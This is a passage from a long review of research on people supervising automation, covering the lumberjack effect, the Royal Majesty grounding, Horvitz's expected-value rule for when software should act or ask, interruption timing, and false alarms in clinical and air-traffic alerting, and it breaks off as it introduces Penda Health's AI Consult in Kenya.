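More automation therefore went with better results when the automation worked and worse results after it failed. Christopher Wickens, one of the team, named this the "lumberjack effect", since taller trees fall harder. The table doesn't show how much the experiments disagreed, though. Awareness fell in five experiments, rose in two and didn't change in four. The measure of awareness also included certain mistakes, such as following bad advice from the automation, so it isn't fully separate from performance.

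Six experiments covered the step from automation that interprets information to automation that chooses an action. The score for performance after a failure was −0.90, but this number deserves little weight because only two of the six experiments measured such performance, and Onnasch co-wrote both. If the result is right, designers should worry most about the point where the machine starts making the choice. This idea fits well with what Endsley and Kiris said about passive thinking.

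### The dispute over professional crews

Because few of those experiments used professionals, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's whole control room. The crews carried out realistic procedures with a computer system that guided them through the steps. They worked manually in one condition, and the system did progressively more in the three others.

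More automation was associated with better awareness of the situation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Contrary to expectations, it didn't reduce workload, and crews handled faults no worse than with less automation.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied with five objections:

1. The automation never failed. The fault was a valve in the plant that didn't close, while the procedure system kept working. Help that keeps working might well make a plant fault easier to manage.
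2. The measure of awareness asked how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it's open.
3. When the researchers asked the operators directly about being out of the loop, their ratings followed the predicted pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
4. Only eight crews took part, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.
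5. The study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show whether gains on ordinary days trade off against losses on bad ones.

The first objection is important but slightly too strong, because a valve can realistically stick while the computer carries on with its procedure, and supervisors are there partly to catch such problems. Still, the study can't show how crews would cope if the procedure system itself gave them a wrong step.

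The second and fourth objections are probably more damaging, because together they make it uncertain whether the favorable findings about awareness, and the lack of unfavorable ones about faults, can be trusted.

The difference in setting could explain much of the disagreement, even if all the results are right. Licensed operators train regularly in simulators, which is one of the remedies Bainbridge recommended, so their good performance doesn't count against her argument. They work in crews, and one member can notice what another has missed. They also had no unrelated task competing for their attention, and people without competing tasks caught failures well in the 1993 experiment. Finally, automation in laboratory experiments often fails at random, while professionals may learn which conditions their equipment handles badly and watch more carefully then.

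Jamieson and Skraaning also argue, more generally, that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so nobody can predict how a control room crew will behave by scaling up results from a student at a screen. This is a good reason to run more studies with professionals, but it also limits how far their own result applies to pilots or drivers.

Professionals sometimes lose track of the situation, as crews did in about 58% of the 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents that Gawron lists. Such a list can't show whether more automation makes this more likely, because it leaves out the flights on which crews noticed the problem in time.

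Research on partly automated cars is also divided. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) cites some studies that found supervising the car leaves drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, and others that found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some studies also report that drivers look away from the road much more when the system is on.

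### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

An automation surprise occurs when a system does something its operator did not expect or cannot explain. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied them among airline pilots in the 1990s. They often happen because the automation has changed mode, or way of working, and the crew hasn't noticed. The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground in 1995 after its officers missed a mode change for more than a day.

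The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June with about 1,500 people on board. Its autopilot followed a planned route using positions from a GPS receiver. Within about an hour, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. Dead reckoning doesn't allow for wind and currents that push the ship sideways, so the error can grow throughout the voyage.

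The receiver sounded a brief, quiet alarm and showed "DR", for dead reckoning, in small type. The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to recognise this change, so it went on steering by the estimates as if they were satellite positions. The autopilot would sound an alarm if the GPS position differed too much from its own estimate, but that estimate was also dead reckoning from the same heading and speed, so the two agreed.

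The officers regularly plotted the ship's position from the GPS receiver but didn't compare it with the position from a second receiver, which used radio signals from land. The second receiver was working and would have revealed the error. On the second evening, the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar roughly where he expected one from the chart, and mistook it for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. The next officer on watch never saw the following buoy but told the captain that the ship had passed it. At 10.25 that night the ship ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought they were, but nobody was injured.

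The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, and also faulted the cruise line's training and the design of the bridge equipment. The officers were in the position Bainbridge had described, monitoring equipment they had no obvious reason to doubt. Their conduct could still be called bad seamanship, since a glance at the second receiver would have been enough to reveal the problem.

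Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously". People often get gradually worse at a task as conditions deteriorate, and engineers had listed this as an advantage of humans over machines. Bainbridge thought machines should not copy it, because a gradual failure is hard to spot. The fallback on the Royal Majesty's receiver kept a plausible position on the screen. If the receiver had gone blank instead, the officers would presumably have switched to the other one.

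*Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010), written to help the US nuclear regulator review control rooms, recommends that automation inform people in good time when it becomes unreliable, and that displays help operators work out whether a fault is in the automation or in the equipment connected to it. The ship's receiver arguably met the first recommendation, at least technically, because its display showed the letters "DR". A better test would be whether an officer with other things to do notices the change.

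### Changing who does the work

If people lose track because they do nothing for long periods, an obvious remedy is to give them some of the work back from time to time. O'Hara and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. In adaptable automation, the person decides when to change the division of work, while in adaptive automation the system changes it in response to a trigger such as worsening performance, a high workload, a bodily measurement or a critical event in the plant.

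Bainbridge described an early adaptive design from 1979 in which a computer took over decisions sooner when the operator was already busy. The computer stepped in when one other task was waiting if the operator was controlling the process by hand, but only when three tasks were waiting if an autopilot was in control.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, present adaptive automation as a possible way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks, which include weaker awareness and more trouble returning to manual control. In a cockpit, for example, the pilot might do a task by hand in quiet periods and let the computer do it when another task gets harder. This would give the pilot some practice, as well as help when it was most useful.

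O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, reviewed the research for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and found that adaptive automation generally improved both task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. It also helped operators recognise failures and recover from them, but the research on this was limited, even though recovery from failures is the main reason to want adaptive automation. They also found that these systems worked better when they followed the etiquette that human crew members use with each other.

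A side effect of adaptive automation is that the system takes the initiative in deciding who does what. The operator has to keep track of both the plant and which tasks are currently theirs. Bainbridge warned that people who don't know what the computer is handling face the same confusion as a human team with no clear division of responsibility. People also need time to move from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose when to switch.

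Adaptable automation avoids that kind of surprise because the person makes the change. But making it takes effort, possibly at the worst moment. Bainbridge quoted an observation from 1972 that people let a computer make most of the task assignments when loads were light but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Adaptive designs usually do the reverse and give the computer more to do when the person is busy. The operators may have been wrong to step in, or they may not have trusted the computer when it mattered. Either way, a designer can't assume that people will hand over work just because they have too much.

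Adaptable automation doesn't ensure that anyone practises either. Some people will practise anyway. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators switched the process to manual on night shifts unless managers were there. For everyone else, Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator training where that would be absurd. A fixed schedule can't respond to a sudden rise in workload, but it makes practice predictable, and nobody has to guess who is in control.

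Returning a task to the operator now and then breaks up the monotony without making the equipment worse. The 1993 experiment might suggest another remedy, making automation less steady on purpose so that people keep checking it, but Bainbridge had already advised against artificially increasing the rate of computer failures because operators would stop trusting the system.

### Keeping drivers attentive

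Car makers can't train every driver in a simulator. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) compared seven partly automated cars on sale around 2017 and found that their makers relied heavily on the manual and on warnings given after a driver had stopped paying attention. A Tesla, for example, first displayed a message to hold the steering wheel. It pulsed the edge of the display about 2 seconds later and beeped at 15 and 25 seconds. At about 30 seconds it began to slow down, and by 37 seconds its hazard lights were on.

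Most of the cars monitored the driver's attention through the steering wheel or the car's position in the lane. Only Cadillac used a camera that faced the driver. A driver can hold a steering wheel while thinking about something else, just as an operator can while keeping a log in a control room.

Cabrall and colleagues also reviewed influential research on supervising automation, including work outside driving, and sorted the recommended remedies into six groups. A single study could recommend remedies from several groups.

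| Remedy | Share of studies recommending it |
|---|---|
| Support the person's thinking and understanding of the system | About 70% or more |
| Use information from the task and surroundings | About 70% or more |
| Reduce how long, or how widely, people have to supervise | About half |
| Train, select or reward people for good supervision | About half |
| Change how the role feels, for example by sharing responsibility | Under about 20% |
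| Avoid the supervising role altogether | Under about 5% |

These figures show what researchers recommend, which may not be what works. Few suggest avoiding the role, even though researchers in the field often say that people are bad at it, possibly because they usually study systems that somebody has already decided to build. For a car, avoiding the role would mean either leaving the driver to drive or waiting until the car no longer needs supervision.

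### Supervising AI agents

Office workers now face a version of the same problem. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a commentary on a software blog, applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which are systems that use an AI model and software tools to carry out multistep tasks. It discusses an arrangement in which agents do the work while a person monitors them and may step in if something goes wrong. The commentary reasons from Bainbridge's paper and doesn't report an experiment, so it's worth checking which of the paper's premises apply to AI agents.

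Suppose an insurance company has an agent decide claims and an employee review the decisions. The employee gets less practice at deciding claims, and a new employee may never get any. An employee who used to read the whole file now reads a summary and a recommendation, and this encourages the passive thinking that Endsley and Kiris worried about. If nearly all the decisions are fine, careful checking will rarely seem worth the time. The problem of judgement may be worse than in a chemical plant, because the agent might have read 200 pages in the time the employee takes to read one.

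Time pressure differs between a cockpit and an insurance office, though. Bainbridge thought that people could be "impressive problem solvers" when they weren't in a hurry, and that the simplest response to a failure was an automatic shutdown, wherever that was cheap and easy. A pilot can't stop an aircraft in mid-air, but an employee can usually put an insurance claim aside until tomorrow, then open the file and work out the answer from scratch. This advantage disappears if the company expects the same person to approve several hundred claims a day.

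Older research still shapes advice about new systems, and that advice is sometimes more confident than the research supports. Johnson (2025), writing about human-centred industry, describes the trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failure as clear, and suggests intermediate or adaptive automation as a way to soften it. However, in the meta-analysis that Johnson cites, Onnasch and colleagues found no intermediate level that gave people the benefits of automation without any of the drawbacks, and they specifically doubted the simple rule that medium levels are best.

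Bainbridge set a stricter condition for cases where a person must check a computer's decisions in detail. The computer must then use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. For the insurance company, that could mean an agent that works through a claim in the same order a human would, shows which page each conclusion came from, and decides no more claims in a day than its reviewers have time to read.

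## When should a system speak or act without being asked?

A system that takes the initiative has to guess whether the user wants it to. Suppose someone emails the user, "Lunch on Tuesday?" The email program could open the calendar at Tuesday and fill in an appointment. This saves some clicking if the user plans to accept, but a user who only wanted to see the message now has to close a window.

In the 1990s, researchers disagreed about whether software should make such guesses. The textbook chapter *Automation* describes a debate published in 1997. Pattie Maes argued for software agents that know a user's habits and offer suggestions without being prompted. Ben Shneiderman preferred tools that people operate directly, because users can then predict what will happen and feel in charge. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) tried to combine the two approaches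 by treating each offer of help as a decision under uncertainty. Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, still presents this to students as the "foundational framework for proactive intelligent systems".

### Staying silent, asking or acting

Horvitz's test system, LookOut, worked inside Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut used the text to estimate the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule something. Based on this estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or acted without asking.

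The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. To calculate this, the system needs to know how good each option is if the user wants the help and how good it is if they don't. It then averages the two, weighting them by their probabilities. Here are some invented values for the lunch email:

| Option | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
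| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

When the user wants the appointment, asking is worth slightly less than acting because they have to answer a question first. Doing nothing is still worth 0.4, since they can make the appointment by hand. When they don't want it, a question is easier to dismiss than a calendar they didn't ask for.

The expected values are:

- Act: 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p
- Ask: 0.8 × p + 0.7 × (1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.1p
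- Do nothing: 0.4 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − 0.6p

Asking becomes better than silence where 0.7 + 0.1p = 1 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Acting becomes better than asking where p = 0.7 + 0.1p, which gives p = 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. So the program should stay silent below 0.43, ask between 0.43 and 0.78, and act above 0.78. If it could not ask, it would switch from silence to action at 0.625.

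Each threshold equals the loss from the bolder option when the user doesn't want help, divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from the same option when the user does. For asking instead of staying silent, the loss is 0.3 and the gain is 0.4, so the threshold is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), which is again about 0.43.

The threshold for acting rises when a mistaken action does more harm. Suppose the program also emails an acceptance to the sender. An unwanted acceptance is embarrassing to take back, so its value might be −1 instead of 0. (Horvitz used a scale from 0 to 1, but rescaling all the values to fit would leave the thresholds unchanged.) The loss from acting instead of asking rises from 0.7 to 1.7, and the upper threshold rises to 1.7/1.9, or about 0.89. The lower threshold stays at 0.43, because it depends only on the values of asking and staying silent, which haven't changed. The program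 therefore asks in some cases where it would previously have acted.

The values also depend on the situation. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, and less so on a large screen where a new window covers nothing important. A user in a hurry loses more if the system doesn't help. If being in a hurry lowers the value of silence from 0.4 to 0.2 for a user who wants the appointment, the program should start asking at a probability of 0.33.

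Asking isn't always a sensible compromise. With the original values, if an unwanted question is worth less than about a third, asking is not the best option at any probability.

LookOut could also do less when its confidence was low. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it displayed the relevant week and left the rest to the user. If the user ignored a question, LookOut waited for a time that depended on its estimate of how likely the user was to want help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz's principles include limiting the trouble caused by poor guesses in this way, and letting users easily start or stop the service.

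### What the rule needs

The arithmetic is simple, but the numbers that go into it are hard to get.

The probabilities have to be calibrated, so that when the program estimates an 80% chance that the user wants help, the user does want it about 80% of the time. Suppose the true figure is only 60%. The program acts because 0.8 is above the threshold, but acting is worth only 0.6, while asking is worth 0.76 and staying silent 0.64. The program has followed the rule correctly, but its overconfidence has led it to choose the worst of the three options.

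LookOut's developers initially trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. In most inboxes, probably far fewer than half of the messages concern a meeting. A program trained on an even mix will tend to overestimate p unless somebody corrects for this, and the rarer the goal, the more false offers it will make. LookOut kept learning from each user's mail, which might have reduced the problem.

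The values should be the user's own. LookOut had default values that users could change, or they could set the two thresholds directly. Setting a threshold is probably easier, since few people could say whether a needless question is worth 0.7 or 0.5 to them. Horvitz noted that anyone who picks a threshold still implicitly weighs benefits and drawbacks.

The basic rule also applies to one decision at a time. Suppose 30 emails arrive in a day, each with p = 0.45. Under this rule, the program should ask about all of them, and about 16 of those questions will be unwanted. The expected advantage over silence is only 0.015 per email, so if later questions irritate the user even slightly more than the first, the user would have been better off with no questions. A designer could reduce the value of a question as recent interruptions increase, but would have to find out how quickly it falls. Other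 programs on the same computer may also interrupt the user, and a rule inside the email program can't account for interruptions the program doesn't detect.

A system that stays silent can also create work for its users, and that work adds up. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) studied how office workers responded over two weeks to having email notifications turned off. The workers preferred to keep the notifications despite the interruptions, because without them they had to keep checking for new mail.

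### The cost of bad timing

Even welcome information can arrive at a bad moment. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit who were doing their preflight checklist when an air traffic controller called with new taxiing instructions and a wind shear warning. The crew didn't go back to the checklist, took off with the flaps in the wrong position, mistook the resulting trouble for wind shear, and crashed. The controller had good reasons to call, but the call contributed to the accident.

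Bailey and Konstan (2006) compared interruptions during a task with interruptions between tasks. They used six kinds of main task, including adding, counting and reading, and interrupted people with news headlines or questions about the stock market. Interruptions during a task made people take up to 27% longer, make up to twice as many errors and feel up to twice as anxious.

Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?* (2004), tried to predict good and bad moments to interrupt someone during a task. They asked 25 people to watch recordings of computer work and mark where one step ended and another began, points that psychologists call breakpoints. Sixteen participants then edited documents, summarised video clips and searched for publications. Now and then, a news story filled the screen and they had to choose a headline for it before continuing. An experimenter triggered the story by hand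 at a predicted good moment (such as just after the participant corrected a spelling mistake), at a predicted bad moment (such as while they were typing), or at random.

| Rating | Bad moment compared with good | Random moment compared with good |
|---|---|---|
| Annoyance | 56% higher | 43% higher |
| Frustration | 49% higher | 20% higher |
| Time pressure | 55% higher | 37% higher |

Participants also rated the program as 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at good moments rather than bad ones.

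The comparison with random moments matters more to a designer, because a program that ignores what the user is doing will interrupt more or less at random. All of these ratings differed statistically significantly between good and bad moments, but only time pressure did between good and random moments. With 16 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly people returned to them, but the software recorded times only to the nearest second, which may have hidden small delays. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) cite other experiments in which people took longer to resume their work if they were interrupted when their mental workload was high.

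In these experiments, a person decided when to interrupt. Iqbal and Bailey's *Oasis* (2010) describes software that tries to decide this automatically. Programs send their notification requests to Oasis, which monitors the user's activity and holds each notification until the next suitable breakpoint. Breakpoints can be coarse, medium or fine. For a programmer, switching from code to a media player is a coarse breakpoint, moving between two files in the same project is a medium one, and going from editing to testing the code is a fine one. Earlier experiments had found that interruptions were less disruptive at coarser breakpoints, but waiting for one may delay the notification longer.

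Software can make this trade-off only if it can tell the three types of breakpoint apart. Iqbal and Bailey (2007), in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, found that their models detected breakpoints reasonably well but were worse than expected at identifying the type. Even so, users were less frustrated and reacted faster when notifications came at breakpoints than when they came immediately. A fairly crude detector may therefore be enough to avoid the worst moments to interrupt.

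LookOut had its own timing model. Horvitz measured how long several users spent on a message before opening the calendar, and found that this time increased with message length, up to a point. LookOut could use this to delay its offer until the user had probably finished reading. In terms of the rule, waiting can reduce the harm of an unwanted offer without improving the estimate of p.

McFarlane cites experiments by Speier and colleagues in which interruptions improved performance on simple tasks but reduced it on complex ones.

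### Four ways to interrupt

A system doesn't have to choose for itself when to interrupt its user. McFarlane compared four ways to time interruptions in an experiment with 36 people, mostly engineering students, who played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building. In each trial of four and a half minutes, 59 people jumped, and each had to bounce three times to be safe. Players also received 80 small tasks per trial that required them to match shapes or colours. The matching task covered the game, which kept running.

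| Method | How the matching tasks arrived | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Each one replaced the game at once | Promptest matching, but the most switching between tasks and the most matching errors |
| Negotiated | A flash of 0.15 seconds announced each one, and the player chose when to do it | Most jumpers saved, but players put off the matching and left more of it undone |
| Mediated | The computer usually held them back while several jumpers were on the screen | In between on most measures |
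| Scheduled | The computer delivered all the waiting tasks every 25 seconds | Least switching, but fewest jumpers saved and late, incomplete matching |

One participant's scores give an idea of the size of these effects. Over two trials, this person saved 80 of 118 jumpers without interruptions, 65 with the negotiated method, 46 with the immediate and mediated methods, and 39 with the scheduled one. Individual scores varied a lot, but the group saved significantly more jumpers with the negotiated method than with any other method.

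McFarlane concluded that negotiation is the best general method unless small delays in dealing with the interruption are critical, in which case the system should interrupt immediately. *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction* (McFarlane, 1999), an earlier report on the same experiment, gives the example of somebody chatting with a passenger while supervising a robotic driver. Driving errors matter more than conversational ones, so it would be unwise to use a method like negotiation that lets people procrastinate.

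Negotiation also reduces the need for a good estimate of p. The system only has to announce that it has something, and the person, who knows how busy they are, decides when to look. This works only if the announcement itself causes little disruption, as a brief flash does. A dialogue box that the user has to close before continuing is much more disruptive.

The experiment was a weak test of mediation, because the mediator did little more than count jumpers and never let many tasks build up. A system with a better model of the game could have chosen better moments to interrupt. But the person would also have had to supervise it, since somebody has to notice when the mediator is holding back an urgent message. McFarlane was cautious about applying the results outside the laboratory, partly because the game and the matching tasks were unrelated. In real work, an interruption often concerns the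 task it interrupts.

People also liked different methods. Seventeen preferred the negotiated method, seven the mediated, six the immediate and five the scheduled, and one gave no valid answer. Five people ranked negotiation last. On several measures, people tended to do best with the method they preferred, which is a good argument for letting users choose.

### The Office Assistant

Microsoft's researchers built a system for deciding when to offer help, but the company left it out of the Office Assistant, the animated character it released several years later in Office 97.

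The Lumière research began in 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes an early study of how well human experts could advise users by watching them work. The users did tasks in Excel while an expert in another room watched a copy of their screen and typed advice, which the users thought came from an experimental help system.

The experts could often work out what a user was trying to do, but they found it difficult and were usually uncertain. Bad advice was harmful because users took it seriously even though they knew the system was experimental. Some began trying out features that had nothing to do with their problem. The expert then saw them using the suggested feature, took this as a sign that the guess was right, and gave more advice of the same kind. With practice, the experts became more cautious and started giving conditional advice, such as "if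 you are trying to do x, then...".

The researchers then built a prototype for Excel that covered about 40 problems. It looked for signs of trouble such as searching through menus, undoing a recent action or pausing after a burst of activity. None of these is conclusive, since somebody may pause because the phone rang, so the prototype combined them into a probability that the user wanted help. If this exceeded a threshold, a small window appeared with suggestions. A "volume control" in the window let users move the threshold towards "bother me less" or "bother me more". If the user ignored the window, it displayed an apology and closed, and it didn't return until the most likely topics had changed. The researchers also experimented with setting the threshold by weighing the benefits of offering help against the drawbacks, as in the later rule.

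The Office Assistant covered more possible goals than the prototype, up to thousands in each program. But it kept no lasting profile of the user's skills and used only a few recent actions. It did not use those actions when the user typed a question. The part that estimated the user's needs offered help only when the user asked for it.

The Assistant still interrupted people because the Office team added a separate, fairly simple set of rules that made the character appear with tips. In *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz recalls that the researchers worried this would distract users. They had hoped that later versions would use their probabilities, along with windows that people didn't have to dismiss.

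Horvitz helped design the alternative, so this account isn't neutral, and it includes no test comparing the two versions. The full Lumière system would have made mistakes too, since even the human experts did. However, the volume control and the disappearing window would have made those mistakes less disruptive, and neither depends on the system guessing well. Microsoft could have kept both even with its simple rules for tips.

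The experts' false confirmations are also a problem for software that learns when to step in. LookOut learned from users' behavior, counting a message as relevant if the user opened the calendar or scheduled something soon after reading it. If a system prompts people to do this, it may then treat their actions as evidence that they already wanted help. LookOut avoided some of this in its timing model by storing only cases in which the user had started the scheduling. A system could also occasionally stay silent when it would normally speak, and record whether the user looks for the help anyway.

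## Do people respond to alerts and advice they did not ask for?

A program that correctly predicts someone needs help still achieves nothing if the person ignores it. Much of the evidence on whether people respond comes from medicine, where researchers have run many trials of clinical decision support, software that uses a patient's details to advise the clinician. Some of these systems give advice only when a clinician consults them, while others display it automatically.

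### Automatic advice and advice on request

*Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 70 randomised studies involving about 6,000 clinicians and 130,000 patients. The reviewers recorded whether each system significantly improved clinical practice and which of 15 features it had. They found an improvement in 68% of the trials. Systems that gave advice automatically improved practice in 75% of trials, compared with none of the trials of systems that clinicians had to consult.

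This difference is striking, but the percentages imply that only six or seven trials, about one in ten, tested advice on request. The trials also differed in many other ways. Automatic advice remained the clearest predictor of success after a statistical adjustment for other features, but such an adjustment can't cover every difference. For example, a hospital that builds advice into its daily routine may also train its staff better.

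Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013), in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, similarly analysed 162 trials and found that automatic advice did not predict success. They also found that advice inside electronic records or ordering systems was less likely to work than advice from separate programs, the opposite of what Kawamoto and colleagues had found. Roshanov and colleagues suggested that a prompt loses its effect when it appears alongside several others. Both reviews could be right if the early systems were often the only source of alerts, but neither tested this.

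A better way to answer the question is to compare two versions of the same system. Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues (2018) collected 66 such trials in *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions*. Three compared automatic advice with advice on request.

| | Kawamoto and colleagues | Roshanov and colleagues | Van de Velde and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Compared successful and unsuccessful trials | Compared successful and unsuccessful trials | Direct comparisons of two versions |
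| Automatic advice | 75% of trials succeeded, against none on request | No significant link with success | Clinicians followed recommended practice more often, by a median of 22 percentage points |
| Making clinicians respond or give a reason for ignoring advice | Success rate 41 points higher | Odds of success about 11 times higher | Little or no difference |

Van de Velde and colleagues had low certainty in the 22-point figure because it came from only three trials. It is still the most direct of the three pieces of evidence.

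However, their review found that these design choices had little or no effect on patients' health. Clinical decision support in general has modest effects. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* (2025) cites a 2020 analysis of 122 studies in which these systems increased the share of patients receiving the desired care by 5.8%.

### Why most alerts for rare events are false

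Suppose hospital software checks 100,000 prescriptions for a dangerous error that occurs in 1 of every 1,000. It catches 99% of the prescriptions with the error and wrongly flags 5% of those without it.

Of 100,000 prescriptions, 100 contain errors, and the software catches 99 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 correct prescriptions, which is 4,995. Doctors therefore see 5,094 alerts, of which only 99, or about 2%, are true.

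For half the alerts to be true, there would have to be as many true alerts as false ones. The software could then flag only 99 of the 99,900 correct prescriptions, a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% instead of 5%. Here is what happens with some other changes, still with 100,000 prescriptions:

| Version | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 4,995 | 2% |
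| Catches every error | 100 | 4,995 | 2% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.5% | 99 | 500 | 17% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.1% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Original detector, but 1 in 20 prescriptions has the error | 4,950 | 4,750 | 51% |

How far doctors can trust an alert depends much more on the false-alarm rate and how rare the error is than on catching the last 1% of errors, which makes almost no difference.

In the original version, the software gives no alert for 94,906 prescriptions, only one of which contains the error. So a doctor has good reason to doubt any particular alert but almost no reason to worry when no alert appears.

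A designer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, so that the software needs stronger evidence before it gives an alert, but it will then miss more errors. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), explain that designers usually set a low threshold because they assume that a miss does more harm than a false alarm.

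### Compliance and reliance

*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) studies two ways of responding to an alerting system. Compliance is acting when the system gives an alert, and reliance is refraining from acting or checking when it gives none. For example, a doctor complies by cancelling a prescription after a warning, and relies on the system by signing one unchecked because no warning appeared.

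False alarms and misses should affect these behaviours differently. False alarms occur only when the system gives an alert, so people learn that alerts mean little, and compliance falls. Misses occur only when the system is silent, so people learn to keep checking for themselves, and reliance falls. Lowering the alert threshold to avoid misses therefore encourages people to rely on the system more and comply with it less.

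The separation is less clear in experiments. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley found in 2007 that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. In another experiment, each kind of error reduced both, but false alarms mainly affected compliance and misses mainly affected reliance. False alarms may also reduce reliance because they are easy to notice, and someone who keeps seeing them may start to doubt the whole system. A miss can go unnoticed if nothing bad happens.

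Wickens and Colcombe tested the effect of an alert's threshold on student pilots, who kept a cursor on target with a joystick while watching a small display for aircraft on a collision course. The automatic alert was right about 75% of the time. In one experiment it made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in each set of 80 aircraft, and in the other 4 misses and 16 false alarms. With more false alarms and fewer misses, the pilots complied less, but they steered better and judged conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers can justify some extra false alarms because misses appear to be harmful.

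However, more than half of the aircraft in these experiments were on a collision course. Even in the version with more false alarms, 42 of 58 alerts were true. The result is useful for choosing between a few more misses and a few more false alarms, but it is weak evidence about a system in which 98% of alerts are false.

### The dispute over crying wolf

The "cry-wolf effect" occurs when false alarms make people ignore true alerts or respond to them late. Investigators have partly blamed it for some aircraft collisions. It would be reasonable to expect the effect in air traffic control, where software warns controllers that two aircraft may get too close.

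Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for the effect in records of 495 alerts from live air traffic control, comparing each alert with the aircraft's paths and the controller's actions. Of these alerts, 45% were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared.

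So a high false-alarm rate doesn't always produce the effect. Controllers already watch the traffic on radar, so they can often judge an alert without trusting it. More than half of the alerts were true, a far higher share than in the prescription example. When a conflict was harder to visualise, controllers complied less and relied more on the system. This suggests that people cope better with false alarms when they can easily check the situation themselves.

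The study can't rule out a small effect, because only about 270 of the alerts were true. But Wickens and colleagues were probably right that the alerting software's rules didn't need substantial changes.

Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at en route centers, which handle aircraft between airports, were nuisance alerts, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based these estimates on how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. Nuisance alerts include alerts about real conflicts that the controller has already dealt with, which may explain part of the difference from the 45% that Wickens and colleagues found.

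### When overriding an alert is correct

Clinicians override a large share of alerts. In 2013, Roshanov and colleagues cited estimates as high as 96%. They also cited an earlier study in which the most common reason for overriding alerts was fatigue from ones that were irrelevant, minor or repeated.

A rate like this doesn't show that clinicians are careless. In the prescription example, a doctor who judged every alert perfectly would override 98% of them. A doctor who overrode only 96% would comply with about 204 of the 5,094 alerts, and at least 105 of those would be false. Overriding a true alert can also be correct. A doctor may know that two drugs interact and prescribe them together anyway, with frequent blood tests, because the alternatives are worse.

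Hospitals can reduce overrides by making them difficult, but this doesn't necessarily improve care. Roshanov and colleagues describe a trial of an alert for patients about to take warfarin with an antibiotic that interacts with it. To override the alert, the prescriber had to confirm that the patient had a particular kind of pneumonia or contact the pharmacist. In the control group, pharmacists called prescribers and recommended stopping the combination. Prescribers dropped 57% of the orders with the alert and 13% in the control group.

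The alert was very effective at getting people to comply, but the trial ended early because the alert had inappropriately delayed treatment for four patients, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin.

An override rate is therefore hard to interpret unless somebody also judges whether the alerts and the clinicians' decisions were right. Researchers in Kenya have done this with a newer kind of alert.

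### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a clinician with three years of academic training and a one-year internship. In February 2024, Penda introduced AI Consult, which used a large language model to check a clinician's work on request. To use it, the clinician clicked a button in the patient's electronic record and chose what to get feedback on.

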